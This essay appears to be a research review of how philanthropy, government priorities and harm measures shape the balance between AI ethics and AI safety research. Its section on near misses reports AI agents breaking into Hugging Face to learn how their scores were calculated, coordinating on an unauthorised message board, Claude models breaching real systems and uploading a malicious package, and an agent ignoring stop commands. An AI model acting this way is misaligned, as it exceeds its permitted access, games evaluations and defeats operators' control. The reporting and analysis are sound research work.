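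The rule puts some causes at a disadvantage. When Smith asked why Coefficient Giving didn't spend more on protecting American democracy, Berger answered that it was "not as neglected" as other problems. Harms that are hard to quantify may also get less funding, because a donor can't easily compare a loss of dignity with a number of deaths. However, the organisation has begun to fund some work on social effects. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10–30 million on it, at most 3% of its expected commitments to AI safety in the same year.

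Another objection is that too few people make the funding decisions. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded" and asks other donors to join. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the same post concedes that the field's philanthropic money is concentrated at Coefficient Giving and asks new donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer adds that staff at many organisations that monitor AI companies share a worldview with the companies' employees.

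Coefficient Giving's recent changes give individual grantmakers more influence. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The organisation approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician setting up an institute to get top mathematicians working on AI safety, 12 days after first talking to him. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff write that they also closed a call for proposals so they would have time to find people to fill gaps for which they had received no good applications. Recruiting people for particular projects lets a funder add its own ideas to the research agenda, instead of only supporting ideas that researchers already have.

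Money also affects which researchers are visible. One person interviewed by Bo and colleagues thought that a conference meant to unite the two fields still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the Trump White House has also attacked the effective altruism movement, emphasising its interest in animal welfare and its comparisons of the value of different lives.

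### Grant programmes before and after

The first large safety programme began in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, gave about $7 million to 37 research projects. Elon Musk provided most of the money, and Open Philanthropy provided some. Open Philanthropy then gave about $5.5 million to Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley in 2016 and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Yet three large conferences in 2019 included only nine safety papers in total, according to the LessWrong count.

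Conference papers may be a poor measure of these grants' effect, because safety researchers often published preprints or workshop papers, and the grants also helped build organisations that trained later researchers. Russell was already worried about advanced AI before Open Philanthropy funded the centre, so the money probably affected how many people he could hire more than what he chose to study. The early grants are evidence that philanthropy can sustain a small field for years, but not that it can quickly make the field's subject popular.

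AI safety's sudden loss of funding in November 2022, when the Future Fund collapsed along with FTX, is a better test. The bankruptcy had nothing to do with the quality of safety research, so it would have been a nearly ideal natural experiment if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT 19 days later. Safety papers became more common in 2023 and 2024, but nobody can tell how many more there would have been if the Future Fund had survived.

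For AI ethics, the clearest case is the programme on fairness in AI that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon announced in March 2019. Each promised $10 million over three years. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler objected in *Nature* that companies were trying to shape the science and regulation of AI, citing the programme as an example. Amazon had no say in which proposals won, but it helped choose the subject by agreeing to pay for research on fairness rather than, for instance, warehouse work.

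The programme can't have caused the emphasis on fairness, because fairness was already the main topic at FAccT in 2018. It doesn't seem to have increased that emphasis much either. In Silva and Oduro's data, fairness's share of ethics papers and ethics papers' share of all papers both changed little from 2020 to 2025. The money may still have prevented a decline, particularly when researchers began leaving to work on language models. The programme made its last awards in about 2022, and projects could run for three years, so there has hardly been time to observe the field without it.

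Much later in the growth of safety research, in December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in Superalignment grants of $100,000 to $2 million each for work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team the following May, so there was only one round.

The growth in safety papers in 2024 came too early for the grants to explain it. Grant applications closed in February, and many of that year's conference papers were submitted by then or soon afterwards. The grants could have contributed only modestly to the increase of 702 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found in 2025. With a minimum grant of $100,000, the programme could pay for at most 100 projects, and each would have needed to produce about seven papers to account for the whole increase. The announcement might also have encouraged people who never received a grant, but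 publicity around ChatGPT could have done the same.

The British institute's Alignment Project is too new for such a comparison. It began in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control, and had grown to more than £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first grants. The project invites people from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, so it could show whether money can draw researchers into a subject they had not studied. Researchers could not use it to separate government influence from industry influence, because Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI all support it.

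Philanthropy may also compete with the institute for staff. Berger told Smith that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Coefficient Giving has since given $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist. A rise in papers from Resolution could partly reflect research that would otherwise have been done in government.

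### The political changes of 2025

In April 2025, under the Trump administration, the NSF began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, singling out work on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. It cancelled more than 1,000 within weeks. Many of these were for science education, so the total doesn't measure how much research on AI bias or misinformation stopped.

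The American AI Safety Institute also changed its language. Wired reported in March 2025 that the institute's new agreement with outside partners no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them. In the agreement, the institute asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

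Britain had renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. This favoured subjects associated with safety over those associated with ethics, whereas the American agreement no longer named either.

If government money and priorities influence what researchers study, papers on bias and misinformation should become rarer in the United States than in countries without such cuts. None of the main counts of AI papers has measured this. The figures from Silva and Oduro and from Stanford HAI stop in 2025 and don't link papers to cancelled grants, and the LessWrong count covers only safety. Stanford HAI did find more fairness papers in 2025 than in 2024, but papers for FAccT 2025 were due in January, three months before the first cancellations.

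Later counts of fairness research may be misleading if researchers change their vocabulary. A researcher who used to write about "fairness across racial groups" could describe the same experiment as a test of "reliability across populations" to avoid trouble with a grant. A keyword search, or a language model given only abstracts, might then show a decline in fairness research when only the wording had changed. Comparing the datasets and measurements in the papers would help detect this.

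A court case could help test whether the cuts changed what researchers studied. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered the NSF and other agencies to restore many cancelled grants to researchers at the University of California. The order covered them because of where they worked, regardless of what they studied. One could compare their later papers with those of researchers at similar universities who lost grants on the same subjects and did not get them back. If the second group moved to other topics more often, the loss of money would be a likely reason. The comparison would underestimate the effect of the cuts if the California researchers also became more cautious after learning that the government could cancel their grants.

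New philanthropic money will complicate any such study. Humanity AI began six months after the first cancellations and may support some of the people who lost government funding. Foundations could replace much of the money for small projects on AI bias, but they are less likely to pay for large, long-running surveys.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

Much of the money for safety research comes from people who have invested in the companies being studied. Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz was also an early investor. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 has made this overlap far more important.

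Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. In *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) bases the $80 billion estimate on the share price in the last private funding round. By the time of the listing, the pledges were worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press figure cited in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and recipients open. Sataua adds that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is used.

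Two sources of funding are separate from the founders' pledge. Anthropic has put shares worth about $74 billion into a Public Benefit Fund, which it owns. Around half of its employees take part in a donation programme in which the company adds one or three shares for each share an employee pledges. Canelakes estimates that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares were worth about $144 billion in total at the closing price on 23 November. Anthropic has not said when the fund will start to distribute money, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the $144 billion will probably go to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria prevention.

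These sums rise and fall with the share price. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a non-profit that had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving before it helped investigate OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face. A crash in AI shares could leave such organisations short of money. AI ethics research probably depends more on public funding, so an election may be a greater risk to it than a fall in the stock market.

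Critics worry more about what happens if the shares do well. Transformer quotes a prediction from the Effective Altruism Forum that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them." The outlet, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects the money to favour evaluations, alignment research and practical policy proposals over groups that want to halt AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal is weak evidence of that motive, since a funder could also refuse because it thought campaigning for a pause would fail.

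Recipients can partly protect themselves. METR told Transformer that it doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and has a three-year, $68 million grant from Coefficient Giving, accepts money from AI companies. Policies like METR's can reduce pressure on an organisation's conclusions, but they have less effect on the field's emphasis, because a donor METR turns down can give to another group that studies the same risks.

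Company-linked donors also fund work other than safety. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson valued at about $130 billion, and has given $50 million to 163 community organisations in the United States. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says the grants are unrestricted and recipients can choose whether to use AI at all. The money is meant to help local groups explore what AI could do for them, so it probably won't pay for much research on harm.

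Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market. This is a better test of the funding explanation than most past programmes, because the subject is rare in AI ethics. If funding has been the main obstacle, research on job losses should increase noticeably within a few years, including by people new to the subject. If the money goes mainly to economists who already study automation, it will enlarge an existing group without changing anyone's topic. Either way, researchers would need to search economics journals as well as AI conferences to find most of the papers.

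## Research attention compared with measures of harm

Anthropic's grants may show whether a lack of money has held back research on job losses, but not whether job losses deserve more research than discrimination or misinformation. Judging that requires knowing how much harm each one does, and AI researchers have no equivalent of the disability-adjusted life-years that health researchers use. The available substitutes are reported incidents, lawsuits, surveys and lists of risks. The distribution of research across harms does not closely match any of them. These measures also give different results, most of all for jobs and loss of control, so a harm can look neglected on one measure and overstudied on another.

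### Reported incidents

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it, usually against news reports. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, found 1,256 incidents in it in November 2025, supported by 6,163 news reports. A project at MIT uses a language model to sort the incidents into seven domains. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the totals for June 2026, when there were 1,498 incidents:

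- malicious use of AI: 567
- failures and limitations of AI systems: 314
- discrimination and toxic content: 243
- misinformation: 196
- privacy and security: 112
- people's reliance on AI and loss of autonomy: 42
- social, economic and environmental harm: 24

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious use made up 35% of incidents overall but 57% of those from 2025, and most of it was fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Neither of Silva and Oduro's topic lists for ethics and safety papers has a category for fraud, so their counts don't measure how many papers deal with the most common kind of incident.

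The number of AI incidents recorded depends heavily on where people look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, 25 of them about political manipulation. Fourteen of those 25 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton, who edits the database, had decided to go through its local press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead runs a largely automated monitor, which lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 cases involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

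Growth in these counts is also hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's figures of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. But TIME attributes part of the rise in reports to greater media attention, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The main databases all rely on the news, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) points out, so they probably miss harms that the news doesn't cover.

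*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that because so many AI harms go unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most harms. A lower bound can show that a harm exists, but it doesn't help rank harms, since some go unreported much more often than others. For example, if a company hires ten fewer graduates because of AI, journalists may have no event to cover. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found no more than three social, economic or environmental incidents in any year.

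A count also ignores severity. The database recorded one incident for a delivery robot that hit a bus shelter in Chicago and one for a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved. The MIT project also rates severity, but *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) describes a pilot test on ten incidents in which two expert reviewers reached only "fair" agreement on severity, with a score of 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Giudici and colleagues used the project's severity ratings to measure how concentrated each kind of harm is. Environmental harm was among the most concentrated, but a concentrated harm can still be small in total.

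### Lawsuits, surveys and lists of risks

Lawsuit counts are a poor measure of how large a harm is, although each suit shows that somebody cared enough about the harm to go to court. A novelist can sue a company that copied her books, but a worker whose employer replaces him with a chatbot often has no legal claim. A ranking by lawsuits would put copyright far above job losses, whatever their relative size. *AI Harmonics* (2025) also finds litigation records poorly suited to comparing harms, because they describe the legal questions in a case and contain little about its effects on different groups.

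Surveys can cover harms that never appear in court records or news reports. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. Assuming nobody took extra precautions, the experts put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. They put it at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

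The threshold makes these figures hard to compare. It equates a death with $100,000, and a 1% fall in American economic output would exceed it. Unemployment could therefore count as a catastrophe much more easily than a risk that mainly kills people. The experts also estimated only risks within their own expertise, and people may specialise in a risk because they already think it serious. When all the experts chose their three main worries from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it had ranked 20th for severity.

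The public worries more about present harms than existential ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that Americans considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and roughly equal in impact. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for a campaign group, found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more than messages about extinction did. Public opinion is a flawed baseline, because people learn about many AI harms from the same news reports that fill the incident databases.

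The last baseline is the MIT AI Risk Repository. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted 1,612 risks from 65 documents that classify the risks of AI. The collection has since passed 1,700 risks from 74 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. Harms rank differently depending on whether one counts documents or individual risks. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of documents and toxic content in 33%, but toxic content accounts for more of the individual risks (8%, compared with 6%), presumably because some documents divide it into many kinds.

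A more serious problem is that using the repository to test research priorities is partly circular, because it measures what people write about. Of the nine new documents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists, one is a research agenda with over 200 questions about aligning language models, and two others classify publicly reported incidents. The repository is therefore not fully independent of either the research or the incident databases.

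### Where the measures agree and conflict

The table compares Silva and Oduro's counts of papers with the incidents in Giudici and colleagues' data, the share of documents in Slattery and colleagues' repository that mention each harm, and the estimates Saeri and colleagues collected for a future with cost-effective precautions. The categories only roughly correspond.

| Harm | Papers, 2020–2025 | Incidents to June 2026 | Documents that mention it | Experts' chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
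|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 1,778 | 243, including toxic content | 63% | 5–10% |
| Misinformation | 187 | 196 | 46% | 5–10% |
| Dependence on chatbots | No category | At most 42 | 32% | 5–10% |
| Job loss | At most 58 | At most 24 | 41% | 11% |
| Loss of control | 28, including other catastrophic risks | Few of the 314 system failures | 48% | 9% |

Misinformation looks understudied on most of these measures. Discrimination has nearly ten times as many papers as misinformation but only about a quarter more incidents, and the experts ranked false information fifth of 24 for severity. However, false information was one of the largest safety topics in Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword search, and social scientists publish many studies of it in general science journals, so Silva and Oduro's count may have missed much of the research.

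Job loss looks like one of the smallest harms in incident reports, but the experts rated inequality and unemployment as one of only five risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even after precautions. The incident count deserves less weight here because news reports record gradual change poorly. Dependence on chatbots is harder to judge. Few papers cover it, but the experts considered it one of the less severe risks.

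We can also compare two of the baselines by ranking the seven domains by number of incidents and by share of the repository's risks. The correlation between the rankings is 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Social, economic and environmental harm accounts for most of the difference, since it ranks second in the repository and last among the incidents. Without that domain, the correlation rises to 0.77. Seven categories are too few for a reliable estimate, but the two rankings seem fairly similar for harms that make the news.

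Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, made a similar comparison and added the risks that developers mention in model cards. These are the documents that accompany models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks developers mentioned and 27% of incidents. Developers rarely mentioned social or economic harm. These figures are weaker evidence about individual developers than they seem, because 96% of the cards' risk sections were exact copies of others.

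Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers and developers both overlook malicious use and misinformation, but that researchers, unlike developers, pay attention to social and economic harms before those harms reach the news. By "researchers" they mean the people who described the risks in Slattery and colleagues' repository, and listing a risk takes much less work than studying it. Employment, the devaluing of human work and the environment make up about 9% of the risks in the repository, while papers on labour and the environment make up 1.4% of the ethics and safety papers that Silva and Oduro examined. The two shares should be closer if researchers studied harms in proportion to how important they thought them, though many of the people who list risks may not write conference papers. Blodgett and colleagues found a similar gap between the harms that authors mentioned and the ones they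 measured.

### Risks that have not happened yet

Incident counts are least useful for rare disasters. Suppose an AI accident has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, but there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that an incident database would contain no such accident after ten years. Ranking harms by incident count would then place it below minor scams. An accident that could never happen would leave the same empty record, so researchers have to estimate the probability from theory, experiments and near misses.

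Several near misses occurred in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their scores were calculated.

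Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the behaviour, but judged it misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

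Loss of control has now happened, but we can't infer from these cases how likely an unrecoverable loss of control is. People regained control each time, and the agents were taking tests that encouraged them to attack computer systems. The number of recorded incidents will also rise if companies run more of these tests or disclose more of the results.

The database was also slow to reflect the change. Atherton grouped 11 of the 148 new incidents under agents and cybersecurity, including one in which an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment despite commands to stop. Several important cases from late July missed the cutoff for that batch.

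### Whether research came before the harm

Research on loss of control came before the recorded harm, so it cannot have begun as a response to that harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned in 2016 about systems that earn a reward without doing the intended task, ten years before agents attacked a company to find out how a test scored them. The number of safety papers was also growing quickly well before July 2026. Expected harm could explain this early work.

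Large studies of dependence on chatbots came after the product's release. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published theirs in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out. Cases took even longer to appear in the incident database. At least eight of the 11 that Atherton grouped under chatbots and personal harm happened before 2026, including suicides and attacks in which a chatbot allegedly played a part. Such cases are also a poor measure of ordinary dependence, which may make someone lonelier without ever being reported in the news.

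AI ethics researchers left most of the study of automation to economists, who had begun it long before chatbots. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Evidence of actual losses came later and is still disputed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption of the American labour market as a whole in autumn 2025. Both findings could be right, because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce.

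Research attention did not follow a common pattern across the three harms. Researchers anticipated one harm years in advance, were late to another, and left most of the work on the third to a different discipline.

### The argument about distraction

Many critics think talk of extinction has drawn attention away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, and said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). The usual argument is that attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, and a dramatic but speculative danger can take up more than its share of them. Technology companies may also prefer a debate about future machines to one about the products they sell now.

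Silva and Oduro go further, arguing that political influence and money have helped AI safety overshadow harms to Black people. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter." This reasoning could justify ranking almost any present harm below the risk of extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York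 Times* so that they differed mainly in content. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three questions.

The existential headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The increase was smaller in the third study (0.12) and could have been due to chance.

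One result suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about it rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after adjusting for the number of tests. The larger third study found a small difference in the opposite direction, which was also compatible with chance.

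The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the experiments as a refutation of the whole distraction argument. But the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi used to test distraction let a participant give both kinds of harm nine out of ten, whereas a funder has to divide a limited budget between them. The study also measured responses to a single set of headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

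Nobody has tested directly whether funding for work on existential risk diverts money from ethics research. The number of ethics papers kept rising as safety papers multiplied, so ethics research did not collapse, but it may have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. Whether money is diverted also depends on the funder. If Coefficient Giving had spent less on AI safety, the money might have gone to malaria prevention instead of research on fairness. Britain's AI Security Institute is a more plausible example of diversion, because it decided not to focus on bias while continuing its work on loss of control.

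Researchers can also shift their time from one harm to another. The earlier work of people who joined AI safety after 2022 would help show whether safety grew by drawing researchers away from AI ethics. It probably did in part if many of them had worked on fairness, but probably drew few away if most had been trying to make models more accurate.

### The complaint that catastrophe was neglected

People who worry about extinction have also long complained of neglect. As recently as 2020, only 0.5% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count were about safety. *Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. If that estimate is even close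 to correct, safety research in 2020 was very small relative to the risk.

The principle is sound, but it doesn't establish how much research is enough, and the 3% is a judgement that we can't check against past cases. The complaint is also weaker than it was in 2020, at least about money, because philanthropic funding for safety has grown so much. It still partly holds for published research, since even Silva and Oduro, who think safety gets too much attention, found very few papers mainly about catastrophic risks.

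The two complaints are compatible because most AI research is about neither kind of harm. Ethics and safety papers together made up 9.2% of the 69,290 papers that Silva and Oduro examined. Researchers could do more work on both job losses and loss of control by shifting effort from the subjects of the other 90.8%.
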